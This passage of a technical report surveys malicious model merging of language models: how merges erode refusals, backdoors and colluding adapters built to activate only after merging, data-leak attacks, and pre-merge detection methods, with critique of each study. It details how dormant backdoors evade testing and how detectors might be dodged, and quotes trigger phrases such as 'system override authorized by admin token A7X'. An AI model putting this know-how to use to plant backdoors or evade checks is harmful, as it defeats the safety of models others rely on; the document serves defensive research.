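# Defences against malicious model merging

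## What model merging is and how it can weaken safety training

Model merging builds one neural network from several by combining their weights, the numbers a network learns in training. The models must share an architecture, and merging them takes little or no further training. For example, averaging the weights of a language model tuned for mathematics and another tuned for medical questions can produce a single model that has some of both skills and needs no more compute to run than either. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) traces the idea to 2018 work on averaging successive checkpoints of one training run. Large pretrained models later made it practical to merge models tuned for quite different tasks.

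According to *Model Merging* (2026), people can also merge models on consumer hardware, sometimes without a graphics processor, and may need only enough expertise to choose a few coefficients. The merger (whoever picks the models and combines them) can download all the models from a public hub such as Hugging Face, from contributors they have never met. A stranger's model can carry harmful behaviour into the merge, and merging can also weaken the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests.

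It is hard to determine how many merged models exist. The best count comes from *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (Cebrian, 2026), which uses a July 2025 snapshot of 1.86 million Hugging Face models. Among recorded links whose parent was a text-generation model, 11,594 led to merges, 22,928 to fine-tunes and 10,487 to quantizations (compressed copies). There are fewer merged models than merge links, because each merge has several parents. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025), the source study for that snapshot, calls merges "considerably more rare" than other derivatives. Its counts include only the relationships that uploaders logged, and *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) reports that fewer than 30% of Hugging Face models name a parent.

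Other estimates are higher. *When Skills Meet Safety* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports tens of thousands of merges on public hubs but cites no source. *Model Merging* attributes roughly 30% of the entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, directly to merging. That share won't hold for Hugging Face as a whole, which lists almost three million models of every kind, because a leaderboard attracts people who are trying to climb it. Merges are probably a small fraction of that total and a much larger fraction of the language models that enthusiasts rank against each other.

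### The arithmetic of a merge

A merge starts from a base model, the shared model of which all the ingredients are fine-tuned copies. Subtracting the base model's weights from a fine-tuned model's weights gives a task vector, a record of everything that fine-tuning changed. The merger multiplies each task vector by a number, its merge coefficient, and adds the results to the base. Ma and colleagues write the general formula as

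$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \sum_i \lambda_i\, f(\tau_i), \qquad \tau_i = \theta_i - \theta_{\text{base}}$$

where θ stands for a full set of weights, τᵢ for the task vector of model *i*, λᵢ for its merge coefficient, and *f* for whatever processing the merge rule applies to a task vector first. The named algorithms differ mostly in *f*.

Plain averaging leaves the task vectors unchanged and gives each of *n* models the coefficient 1/*n*. The base then cancels out of the formula, leaving the mean of the models' weights. Every contribution, whether a useful skill or a harmful one, shrinks as the number of models grows.

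Task arithmetic also uses the task vectors unchanged, but it lets the person merging the models choose the coefficients, which need not add up to one. *Data-driven Clustering and Merging of Adapters for On-device Large Language Models* (2026) treats it as the simplest option. A negative coefficient subtracts a behaviour from the model, and that behaviour can be refusal.

TIES is designed to stop task vectors from interfering with each other. It resets weights that changed only a little to their base values. Where the remaining changes to a weight differ in sign, it keeps only the changes whose sign has the larger total and averages them. For example, if three models change a weight by +0.6, +0.2 and −0.3, the positive changes total 0.8 and the negative 0.3, so TIES discards the −0.3 and averages the other two to +0.4. A plain average of all three would give about +0.17.

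DARE randomly drops a share of the changes in a task vector and scales up the rest to compensate. If it drops 90% of them, it multiplies the remaining 10% by ten, which keeps the expected size of each change the same. People who merge models often run DARE first and then apply TIES to the remaining changes.

Much of what people download for merging consists of LoRA adapters, which are small updates distributed separately from the models they modify. For a chosen weight matrix, training freezes the original numbers and learns two thin matrices whose product is the change. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix (about 16.8 million numbers), a rank-16 adapter needs only 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many. Multiplying the thin matrices gives an ordinary task vector for that layer, so the formula applies as before. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* finds that developers who build on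 newer generative models such as Llama 3 overwhelmingly use adapters.

It is a little surprising that adding up weights works at all. Two networks trained from different random starting points may compute the same function with their internal units in a different order, and averaging them mixes unrelated units into nonsense. Fine-tuned copies of one base model keep the base's ordering, and they also stay close together. Song and Zheng give a bound that shows why closeness helps. For two models θ₁ and θ₂ with average θ_avg,

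$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_{\text{avg}}) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathcal{L}(\theta_1)+\mathcal{L}(\theta_2)\big) \le \frac{L}{8}\,\lVert\theta_1-\theta_2\rVert^2$$

Here 𝓛 is the loss (the model's error on some data) and *L* limits how sharply the loss surface can curve. The smaller the distance between the models, the less performance can be lost by averaging them. But the guarantee covers only the data used to compute the loss. If that data is mathematics and medical questions, the bound does not cover refusals, and the usual merge rules are designed to keep skills and reduce interference between them.

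### Refusals, and how researchers count their failure

Safety alignment is the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, together with the refusing behaviour that results. Ma and colleagues rely on work by Qi and colleagues from 2025, who found that aligned models' refusals depend mainly on the first few tokens (words or word fragments) of the answer. A language model writes one token at a time, conditioning each on those before it. Once an answer opens with an apology, even a model with no safety training will tend to continue the refusal, so alignment training can reach its goal by changing little besides the opening. But if something makes the model open with cheerful agreement, it has little tendency to return to refusing later in the answer. A change in the weights may therefore weaken safety just by altering the probabilities of a few opening words, without erasing everything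 the model learned about harm.

Researchers usually report the damage as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts that produce the harmful output. A merged model can have a low ASR on one kind of attempt and a very high ASR on another, so readers need to know which kind was used to interpret the figure. A static test gives the model a fixed list of harmful prompts and scores each response for compliance. In a jailbreak search, an attacker keeps adjusting the input based on one particular model's answers or gradients until the model complies or the budget runs out. Tests for a backdoor (harmful behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, the trigger) use inputs that contain the trigger.

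The choice of judge matters nearly as much. For their static test, Ma and colleagues gave each model 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, and counted a success only when two automatic classifiers both flagged the answer as unsafe. This rule matched the human label on 84 of the 100 answers they labelled by hand. One of the classifiers, Llama Guard 3, gave attack success rates 10 to 40 percentage points higher when used alone. That difference is as large as many of the improvements reported for defences, so attack success rates from studies with different judges shouldn't be compared directly.

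A merge's effect on safety is the change in attack success rate (ASR) from the model's rate before merging, which may already be well above zero. Under the stricter two-judge rule, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started with a static ASR of 0.20 and Mistral-7B-Instruct with 0.48.

### A toy merge

Suppose a single number measured refusal. An aligned model has a refusal score of 1.0, and a contributor's task vector subtracts 1.0 when applied at full strength. At a merge coefficient of 0.25, the merged model scores 1.0 − 0.25 = 0.75. At 0.5 it scores 0.5, and at 1.0 it scores 0, which means the alignment is gone.

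The toy example is more realistic than it looks. Ma and colleagues cite Arditi and colleagues, who found in 2024 that refusal depends on roughly one direction in a model's internal activations, and they ran a related check on the weights. Removing the strongest refusal direction from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct raised its static ASR from 0.20 to 0.64, but lowered its scores on school mathematics and general knowledge by only about one point out of 100 each. Someone merging models who checked only utility, meaning performance on the ordinary tasks they built the model for, would have noticed nothing wrong.

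The straight line in the toy example is misleading. A model either refuses a request or complies with it, so its behaviour may not change until the score falls below some threshold, and then it may change abruptly. If the threshold in the example were 0.6, the merge at 0.25 would look safe and the merge at 0.5 would comply. The layers of a network also feed into one another, so the effect of changing one layer depends on what the merge did to the others. And because each token affects the next, a slight change in the probability of the first word can change the whole answer. Halving a task vector therefore doesn't reliably halve the harm, and someone merging models can't test one coefficient and infer the results for the others.

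### Merging an aligned model back toward its base

"Base model" can mean either an aligned chat model or a raw pretrained model, and the difference matters for safety. If the base is an aligned chat model, its refusals are part of θ_base, and the contributed task vectors can subtract from them, as in the toy example. If the base is a raw pretrained model, alignment is itself a task vector, and any coefficient below 1 shrinks it, even when no ingredient is malicious.

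*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) studies the second situation and shows why someone with no malicious intent would have good reason to merge this way. Instruction tuning, which turns a raw model into an assistant, tends to make the model overconfident. Merging the tuned model partway back toward its base recovered some of the lost calibration (the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right). For Gemma-3-12B, a halfway merge cut the calibration error on a hard knowledge test from 0.53 to 0.27 and raised accuracy from 39.8% to 44.1%.

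They then ran two safety benchmarks on Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B, at nine coefficients from 0.1 to 0.9. ToxiGen draws on machine-generated hate speech, and higher scores count as safer. WMDP tests for hazardous knowledge, so lower scores count as safer. The table below gives some of their results and scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions such as a minimum length.

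| Coefficient on the instruction-tuned vector | Gemma ToxiGen | Gemma WMDP | Gemma IFEval | Qwen ToxiGen | Qwen WMDP | Qwen IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 43.2 | 56.2 | 19.4 | 60.3 | 60.8 | 29.4 |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 58.8 | 47.5 | 58.5 | 62.1 | 51.4 |
| 0.7 | 54.6 | 58.5 | 55.5 | 58.3 | 62.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.9 | 58.2 | 58.3 | 76.2 | 58.1 | 62.1 | 56.8 |
| 1.0 (instruction-tuned) | 86.4 | 56.4 | 77.1 | 82.8 | 58.4 | 71.4 |

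Hazardous knowledge barely changes, as expected, since it comes mostly from pretraining and both parents have it. The drop in the ToxiGen column is alarming. If the score changed linearly with the coefficient, Gemma would score about 82 at 0.9. It scored 58.2, so moving a tenth of the way back to the base model removed about two-thirds of the safety gain from instruction tuning, while its instruction-following score dropped by only one point. Qwen lost its entire ToxiGen gain in the same step.

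Neither benchmark measures refusals, so the sweep yields no attack success rate, and someone ought to repeat it with harmful requests. Gemma's ToxiGen score stays at 43.2 or 43.3 from the base model to the halfway merge, which suggests that the test has reached its floor there and can't distinguish those models. Hu and colleagues don't explain the abrupt change between 0.9 and 1.0.

They argue that the base model forms a "safety floor" because it is already public, and that any merge between the base and its instruction-tuned version is "inherently at least as safe as the base model alone". Their results don't support this guarantee. All nine Qwen merges scored below the Qwen base on ToxiGen (57.8 to 59.3, against 60.3), and all nine Gemma merges showed more hazardous knowledge than the Gemma base. The gaps are small (at most 2.6 points) and come without error bars, so they may well be noise.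 But because merging is non-linear, there is also no reason to expect such a guarantee.

The base model is also the wrong comparison for most purposes. A raw base model is of little use to someone with bad intentions because it follows instructions badly. Gemma at 0.9 follows them almost as well as the finished assistant does, but its ToxiGen score is much closer to the base's, so it may be more useful to such a person than either parent. People who download a merge of a well-known assistant will expect it to be as safe as that assistant. Even if the floor held, it would not apply to a merge that includes a third party's task vector. Hu and colleagues do warn that merging toward the base can dilute guardrails, and they tell practitioners to test safety thoroughly before using such a model.

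### Two attackers with different powers

A malicious contributor uploads a model or adapter that looks useful and waits for an honest user to merge it. The upload may contain a backdoor, or it may be a dormant contribution, which behaves safely alone and causes harm only once merged. The attacker controls only this upload and usually has to guess which other models, merge rule and coefficients the user will choose. The user wants a safe result and can inspect, adjust and test the models.

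A malicious merger is someone who uses model merging to strip the safety alignment from an honest developer's model. This attacker has the aligned weights, chooses the merging rule and coefficients, and can try as many combinations as they like without having to deceive anyone. Checks that depend on the merger's cooperation are useless because the merger is the attacker, and the developer can act only before releasing the weights.

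Merging can weaken safety training even without an attacker. Ma and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Hammoud and colleagues that naively merging skill models into an aligned model degrades its safety. It is also easy to include an unsafe model by mistake. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) used 12 public fine-tunes for each base model, and the lists for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each include an "abliterated" model, one whose refusal direction has been deliberately removed. Both models have "abliterated" in their names, but models derived from them may not. Their documentation may not reveal it either, since Laufer and colleagues found that a derivative's model card, the page that describes it, is on average about half as long as its parent's. People who include an unsafe model by accident can use the same defences that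 work against a malicious contributor.

A defence can act at five points.

| Point of action | Who can act | Against a malicious contributor | Against a malicious merger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks on contributed models before the merge | Merger, model hub | Yes | No, the attacker skips them |
| A merge rule that dilutes backdoors or protects refusals | Merger | Yes | No, the attacker picks another rule |
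| Repair of the finished model | Merger, later users | Yes | Only if the model reaches someone honest |
| Safety tests on the finished model | Merger, later users, model hub | Yes | Only if the model reaches someone honest |
| Safeguards trained in before release | Original developer | Perhaps, if they outlast the merge | Yes, if they hold |

Only the safeguard in the last row constrains someone who maliciously merges models and keeps the result private, and that person has other options besides merging. As Ma and colleagues note, fine-tuning with a LoRA adapter can also undo safety training efficiently, and abliterated versions of popular models are already public. A safeguard that blocks only merging will mostly inconvenience people who can't fine-tune a model themselves.

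## What a malicious contributor can hide in a model

A malicious contributor who expects a model hub or the person merging models to test the upload can design it to pass. It therefore helps to classify malicious contributions by what a test could reveal, and when. Some models are openly unsafe when tested alone. Others contain a backdoor designed to survive merging. Sometimes several models each behave safely alone and cause harm only when merged together. A single dormant model can also become harmful when merged with benign ones.

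### Models that are unsafe on their own

The crudest malicious contribution causes a model to comply with harmful requests whenever anyone makes them. Ding (2026), in *Colluding LoRA*, trained one such adapter for comparison, and it raised the static attack success rate (ASR) of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 5.6% to 52.5%. Testing with a short list of harmful prompts would expose this adapter, but a utility test might not.

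A malicious contributor can also make a merged model leak personal data. *Merger-as-a-Stealer* (Lu, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which the attacker contributes a model that answers questions about private people without refusing, then asks the merged model for details that someone else's model had memorised. (The paper calls the attacker a "merger", but this report uses "contributor".) The attacker needs access only to the finished merge, not to the other model or its training data.

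Lu and colleagues tested this on five chat models that they had trained to memorise 200 pairs of names and e-mail addresses from the Enron corpus, a public archive of company e-mail. Before merging, the models reproduced at most 3.5% of the addresses exactly. After a merge that gave the malicious model a coefficient of only 0.2, each of the five reproduced 76% if its developers had used one common alignment method, and 41.5% to 70% if they had used another. Because the models were deliberately trained to memorise the addresses, the 76% doesn't measure how much an ordinary fine-tune would leak. The identical figure across five different models suggests that they had memorised only about 76% of the addresses, and that the merge removed almost all of the refusals that had protected them.

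Lu and colleagues argue, mostly correctly, that someone who assesses only the merged model's skills can't detect the attack. In one test, the malicious model was also a mathematics specialist. The merged model solved 45% of a set of school problems, against 64% for the original specialist, and gave out 46% of the addresses. Someone merging models would probably attribute the 19-point drop to ordinary dilution. But when the malicious model specialised in following instructions, the merged model's coding score fell from 37% to 6%, which should raise suspicion.

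A direct question about a private person would have exposed the malicious model before the merge. But a static safety test made up of requests about weapons and malware may not include such a question, so even an openly unsafe model can pass it.

### Backdoors that survive the merge

Tests on ordinary inputs can't reveal a backdoor. For a while merging looked like a partial remedy, since a small merge coefficient weakens the backdoor too. *BadMerging* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect on image classifiers. In the contributed model, a standard backdoor worked on 100% of images containing the trigger, but it worked on 5% after the researchers merged that model with five clean ones at a coefficient of 0.3.

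The first backdoor designed specifically for model merging keeps working over a wide range of merging coefficients. Its attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered images that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class, was 100% before the merge and 98% after it. Across five merge rules, including TIES, the ASR stayed between 97% and nearly 100%, while the best of the older attacks never got above 28%. Adding more honest models helped only a little, as the ASR fell from 100% with two models in the merge to 92.5% with eight.

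The merged model's ordinary performance did not reveal the attack. Its accuracy on clean images averaged 76.4%, compared with 76.5% for a merge without a malicious model.

The backdoor can also affect tasks other than the contributor's own. Someone who supplies a classifier for everyday objects can make the merged model misread traffic signs, even though its ability to read them came from a different contributor. In Zhang and colleagues' test, the merged model mistook other signs for stop signs in 93% to 99% of attempts, depending on the merge rule. A person merging models who checks only the skill that a suspicious model was supposed to add would miss this attack.

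It is less clear how well such backdoors can make a chat model comply with harmful requests. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Merging-Conditional Backdoor Un-alignment Against Large Language Models*, adapted one for that purpose. Its attack success rate in merged models never exceeded 47%, and was 0% in every merge of Qwen-3.5-9B. But they used it as a baseline for their own attack and had also tried to mask the backdoor before merging, so the result may understate what a determined attacker could do.

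A backdoor that survives merging is already active in the uploaded model, so a defender who guesses the trigger or detects its traces can find it before the merge.

### Why safe parts can make an unsafe whole

Suppose a model stops refusing harmful requests once its weights have moved 1.0 in a particular direction, and two uploaded models each move them 0.6 in that direction. Each model still refuses when tested alone. Adding both task vectors to the base model at full strength moves the weights 1.2, so the merged model complies. Testing the two models separately doesn't reveal this, even though each test is accurate.

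The outcome also depends on the coefficients. If each were 0.8, the total would be 0.96 and the merged model would still refuse, so the person merging the models might avoid harm by luck and never learn of the danger.

*From Purity to Peril* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes MergeBackdoor, an attack designed to produce several models in which the backdoor trigger does nothing until someone merges them. The attack success rate was no better than random guessing in the separate models, but close to 100% in the merged model. These results held for image classifiers, an older type of text model and two large language models, across 12 datasets.

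Two attacks from 2026 work without the trigger that MergeBackdoor needs, so the merged model complies with plainly worded harmful requests from anyone.

The first is TrojanMerge, from *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). It alters two models so that each keeps most of its refusals but the merged model loses them. The table gives the share of the 520 harmful prompts in AdvBench, a standard test set, that drew a harmful answer.

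| | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original models, each alone | 3.1%, 8.1% | 1.0%, 1.9% | 25.0%, 21.9% |
| Original models merged | 1.9% | 3.1% | 24.0% |
| Altered models, each alone | 26.3%, 29.0% | 23.3%, 3.1% | 23.1%, 26.2% |
| Altered models merged | 71.9% | 81.0% | 85.4% |

Li and colleagues summarise this as a rise from 1.9% to as much as 85.4%, but the two figures come from different model families. The largest rise within one family, Llama 3, is still about 78 percentage points. Where they had not fixed the merge settings in advance, they searched for the most harmful ones, so someone who merged the models unsuspectingly would often see a smaller rise.

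I find the claim that the altered models look safe less convincing. Three of the four altered Llama models gave harmful answers to 23% to 29% of the requests, while none of the originals exceeded 8.1%. The altered Mistral models' safety results don't stand out, but their scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 64% to 48% and 50%. Only one of the six altered models, a Llama 3 fine-tune, stayed reasonably close to its original on both tests. Someone merging models would notice most of these changes if they could compare each model with its original, but they usually have only the upload and its author's claims about it.

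TrojanMerge also shows a limit of the toy example. If harm were a single number, plain averaging would always be safe, because the average of two shifts below 1.0 is also below 1.0. But Li and colleagues got their highest rates with coefficients that added up to 1, in effect a weighted average. Real merges aren't that linear, so a merger can't rely on averaging for protection.

Ding's Colluding LoRA does the same thing with adapters, and hides it much better. It uses two adapters, one for imitating a literary style and one for mathematics. With either adapter alone, a model does the advertised job and refuses harmful requests, but with both loaded at full strength it complies. On AdvBench, each adapter alone had an ASR of 0% on all three chat models that Ding tested, and the pair had 98% to 100%. Those figures somewhat overstate the attack's success, because Ding trained the adapters on other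 prompts from the same collection. On HarmBench, which was not used in training, the pair reached 90% to 95% according to one automatic judge and 48% to 69% according to a stricter one.

The two malicious adapters for Llama-3-8B-Instruct had attack success rates of 0.9% and 1.6% when used alone, according to the stricter judge, compared with 5.6% for the model with no adapter. A benign coding adapter that Ding trained as a control scored 16.0%. A hub that screened these uploads on refusals would have passed both malicious adapters and flagged the benign one.

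Testing each upload with a few popular partners wouldn't have exposed the attack either. The malicious adapters scored 16.4% and 4.3% when each was combined with the coding adapter, close to or below the coding adapter's own score. Only the intended pair reached 60.5%. A hub can't test every combination, because 10,000 adapters form about 50 million pairs and 167 billion sets of three, plus larger sets.

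Whoever merges the models is in a much better position than the hub, because they have to test only the one combination they made. An ordinary static test of the merged model is enough to reveal the damage from attacks that need no trigger. Approving each ingredient separately doesn't protect against these attacks, because the approval doesn't carry over to the merged model.

### One dormant model among honest ones

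Attacks that need several models work only if somebody chooses all of them. Ding suggests that an attacker could present the adapters as a matching set or recommend using them together. Even so, someone merging models would be safe from collusion if they never used more than one model from people they don't trust.

Chen and colleagues developed SMOKE, an attack that plants a backdoor in one model. The backdoor stays inactive until someone merges that model with others built from the same base model. The attacker needn't know which other models will be used or how they will be merged. In their scenario, the attacker advertises the uploaded model as a safety specialist, so that people merge it in the hope of making their own model safer.

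Researchers tested the SMOKE attack on Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-3.5-9B with 120 harmful requests. Before merging, all three malicious models had an attack success rate of 0%, whether or not the requests contained the trigger. The researchers then merged each with one or two honest models, using task arithmetic, TIES or DARE. The merged models had attack success rates between 86% and 96% with the trigger, and between 0% and 17.5% without it.

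A tester with the right trigger can find a BadMerging-type backdoor in the uploaded model. With SMOKE, even a tester who tried the exact trigger on the upload would have seen only refusals. A backdoor detector also did no better than chance on the malicious models, though it worked well after they were merged.

A static test of the finished merge may also miss the problem. Every Qwen merge had an attack success rate of 0% without the trigger and at least 93% with it. The problem was less well hidden in the Llama merges, which complied with 8% to 17.5% of requests without the trigger, compared with 2.5% for merges with no malicious model. Someone with no clean merge for comparison might well accept that rate.

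Chen and colleagues give a geometric explanation that fits the threshold picture. The safe region is the set of weights at which the model still refuses triggered requests. If merging moves the weights by at most ρ, a model that is safe before the merge and unsafe after it must have started within ρ of the region's edge. In the toy example, the malicious model already stands at 0.9, and an honest model that would also pass any test takes the total to 1.1 by shifting the weights by a harmless 0.2.

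These results show convincingly that one dormant model can be enough, but they come from a small set of merges. Each malicious model was merged with the same one or two partners, and no merge combined more than three models. The main figures also rely on keywords to decide whether an answer counts as harmful, which is cruder than the two-judge rule that Ma and colleagues used. The experiment should be repeated with a dozen partners and a range of coefficients before anyone treats 86% to 96% as typical.

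The table sets out what a tester could see at each stage.

| Contribution | Visible before merging | Visible after merging |
|---|---|---|
| Openly unsafe model | Harmful answers, if the test covers the right kind of harm | Harmful answers, unless the coefficient is too small |
| Backdoor made to survive merging | Harm only on inputs with the trigger | Harm only on inputs with the trigger |
| Several models that are harmful together | Little or nothing in any one model, even with the trigger | Harmful answers to plain requests (TrojanMerge, Colluding LoRA) or only with the trigger (MergeBackdoor) |
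| Single dormant model | Refusals, even with the trigger | Harm with the trigger, and few or no signs without it |

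## Checking models before they are merged

A check before the merge can only find what an upload already contains. It will usually miss a well-made dormant contribution, which refuses harmful requests even when the tester knows the trigger. It can still catch openly unsafe models and ordinary backdoors, which take less skill to make. The tester can run the model on chosen prompts, search for a hidden trigger or output, or compute statistics from the weights without running the model.

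### File scans, hashes and signatures

Model hubs already inspect uploads to some extent. Chen and colleagues point to Hugging Face's 2025 partnership with the security company JFrog, and worry that developers will assume a model is safe to merge because it passed inspection. A malware scan doesn't justify that assumption. It looks for malicious code, which some model file formats can run on the user's computer when the model is loaded. A backdoor is a pattern in the weights, so a file with no malicious code can still contain one.

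Provenance, the record of where a model came from, has similar limits. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if even one byte of the file does, so anyone can use it to confirm that a base model is the version its developer published. But someone who downloads an adapter can't independently verify its training data, training procedure or authorship, as Lelle notes in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026).

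A digital signature on a model file shows that the holder of a particular key approved that exact file. It doesn't show that the model is safe, since a malicious contributor can also sign a backdoored model. Signatures let someone merging models confirm that they downloaded the same file that somebody tested. They also link uploads signed with the same key, which could reveal that two colluding adapters came from the same source, unless the attacker used a different key for each.

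Merging breaks this record because the merged file's hash matches none of its parent models' hashes. Whoever merges the models can restore the record by publishing the parents' hashes, the merge rule, the coefficients and any random seed, so that others can repeat the merge and compare the result. Most uploaders don't name even one parent model. Chen and colleagues recommend taking models from trusted sources, such as the official repositories of large technology firms. That is sensible, but it excludes most of the specialised models that people want to merge.

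### Probing behaviour with prompts

A tester's prompts must include the trigger, or something close to it, to expose a backdoor, and Lelle's experiments show how close it has to be.

Lelle trained adapters for Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct, a small chat model, to label prompts as harmless or as prompt injections (text written to hijack an AI system's instructions). To plant a backdoor, Lelle put a trigger phrase citing an internet standard, "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", in front of some of the injections, labelled them harmless and added them to the 546 clean training examples. With 25 of these added, the adapter labelled every injection in the test set that carried the trigger as harmless. Its accuracy on ordinary inputs was 95.7%, the same as that of an adapter trained only on clean data.

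Lelle's behavioural detector puts each of 21 phrases in front of 60 known injections and records the share that the adapter then labels harmless. Writing that share as $r_p$ for phrase *p*, and *m* for the number of phrases, it computes

$$\text{mean} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_p r_p, \qquad \text{gap} = \max_p r_p - \text{mean}$$

A large gap means that one phrase has an unusual effect, and a high mean suggests that many phrases do. Lelle set each threshold at the highest value among four clean adapters, then tested 30 adapters that each had 15 to 24 poisoned examples in their training data.

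Both statistics caught all 30 backdoors when the list included the trigger. They also caught all 30 when the list left out the trigger but kept five other RFC citations, because the adapters had learned to respond to almost any RFC number. With no RFC citations in the list, the gap caught 25 and the mean caught 26. They missed only weak backdoors, made with 15 to 19 poisoned examples.

So a test phrase that only resembles the trigger can be good enough, but the tester can't easily predict which phrases will be close enough. When Lelle used the same trigger on Llama 3.2 1B, the strongly backdoored adapters responded to the opening word "per" and reacted less to RFC citations than to other phrases that began with "per". A different trigger, "system override authorized by admin token A7X", produced backdoors in Qwen that responded to close variants of the phrase and practically nothing else.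 Without those variants in the list, the three poisoned adapters had gaps of 0.019, 0.025 and 0.031, while a clean one had a gap of 0.029. The gap therefore didn't distinguish the poisoned adapters from the clean one, and the mean clearly flagged only two of the three.

That clean adapter also weakens the claim that the thresholds transfer well. Lelle had set the gap threshold at 0.025, so the adapter would have raised a false alarm even though it was for the same base model and task. The longer list of phrases in this test may explain the difference, but then the threshold also depends on the list.

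### Searching for a hidden trigger or output

Since guessing is unreliable, a defender might have a computer search for the trigger. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) explains why this is harder for language models than for image classifiers. Text is made of separate tokens, so the search can't improve a phrase by small continuous steps as it can with an image. The search space is also large, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁵ five-token phrases. Some words also legitimately push a model toward a particular output. For example, "magnificent" makes a sentiment classifier more likely to answer "positive", so a careless search would report it as a trigger.

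BAIT (Backdoor Scanning by Inverting Attack Target), a scanner from 2025, avoids this problem by searching for the attacker's output instead. Suppose an attacker has trained a model to answer every triggered prompt with "Visit our shop for the best prices". The training teaches the model to begin that sentence when the prompt contains the trigger. It also teaches the model to finish the sentence once it has begun, which the model can do even without the trigger.

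*Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) describes how BAIT uses this. The scanner takes a set of ordinary prompts, supplies one token as the start of the answer, and checks the model's probabilities for what comes next. After "Visit", a clean model continues differently for a question about Paris than for one about toothache, while the backdoored model gives high probability to the same words about the shop in both cases. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token and flags the model if it finds a sequence that stays likely whatever the prompt.

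*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports that BAIT's developers tested it on 153 language models, covering eight designs and six types of attack. It reached an average AUC of 0.98, against about 0.61 for earlier methods. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) adds that the evaluation included three closed OpenAI models, fine-tuned through the company's own service, so BAIT doesn't need access to the weights.

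The TrojAI report describes the attack targets in its poisoned models as fixed sequences of 5 to 20 words. But a backdoor that switches off refusals produces a different harmful answer to each request, so there may be no single sentence for BAIT to find. The answers might share an opening such as "Sure, here is", but models without backdoors use that opening all the time. BAIT looks well suited to finding hidden advertising or propaganda, but much less suited to finding the backdoors that threaten safety alignment.

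### Reading the weights without running the model

A check that needs no prompts would be better suited to a hub with hundreds of thousands of adapters. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) bases such a check on the idea that a backdoor changes the weights in a simpler way than a useful skill does. Any change to a weight matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength called its singular value. A rank-16 adapter adds at most 16 of these patterns to each matrix. A useful skill may need many patterns, while a rule such as "if you see this word, say that one" may need only one or two.

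The detector examines the four projection matrices (query, key, value and output) of one attention layer, the part of the network that determines which earlier tokens matter and what information is carried over from them. It computes five numbers for the change ΔW that the adapter makes to each matrix. The singular values of ΔW are written σ₁ to σᵣ, from largest to smallest.

| Number | Definition | What it measures |
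|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | σ₁ | Strength of the strongest pattern |
| Frobenius norm | Square root of the sum of the squared entries of ΔW | Overall size of the change |
| Concentration | σ₁ / Σσⱼ | The strongest pattern's share of the total |
| Entropy | −Σ πⱼ log πⱼ, with πⱼ = σⱼ / Σσⱼ | How evenly the strength is spread |
| Kurtosis | Kurtosis of the entries of ΔW | Whether a few entries are far larger than the rest |

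For example, if an adapter has four patterns, each with a strength of 1, the concentration is 0.25 and the entropy is 1.39, the maximum for four patterns. If the strengths are instead 3.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the total is the same, but the concentration rises to 0.925 and the entropy falls to 0.35.

Five numbers for each of four matrices make 20 per adapter. A logistic regression standardises these, takes a weighted sum and maps the sum to a score between 0 and 1. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained a separate detector for each of three base models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B. Each had 400 benign adapters, 50 from each of eight datasets, and 100 poisoned ones. They used a fifth of the adapters to set the threshold, placing it a quarter of the way from the highest benign score to the lowest poisoned one.

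The poisoned adapters were trained on data that was 1%, 3% or 5% poisoned. Half used the rare token "cf" as the trigger and half used "Important update:". The held-out test set for each base model had 50 benign and 50 poisoned adapters. All three detectors classified every test adapter correctly.

The result is impressive, but the test was fairly easy. Although the held-out adapters were new, they used the same two triggers as the detectors' training data. The benign test adapters came from four of the eight training datasets and included no coding or classification adapters, even though the abstract lists both among the test tasks. A hub would have to handle triggers and benign tasks that were not in its detector's training data. Zero false alarms among 50 benign adapters is also consistent with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 6%.

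The signal depended on the base model and the layer. The most informative single metric was concentration for Qwen, kurtosis for Llama and entropy for Gemma. A combined measure of how well benign and poisoned adapters separate was 0.79 at layer 21 but only 0.07 at layer 9. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume an attacker who does not take the detector into account. They say an attacker who did so could spread the malicious change over more patterns or matrices, and they leave this case to future work.

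Lelle tried the same general approach on the Qwen 2.5 1.5B adapters. Those adapters modify 196 matrices (seven in each of 28 layers), and Lelle reduced each adapter to 19 summary numbers. The best one starts from the size of each change, adjusted for the size of the matrix, and measures how much that varies across the adapter:

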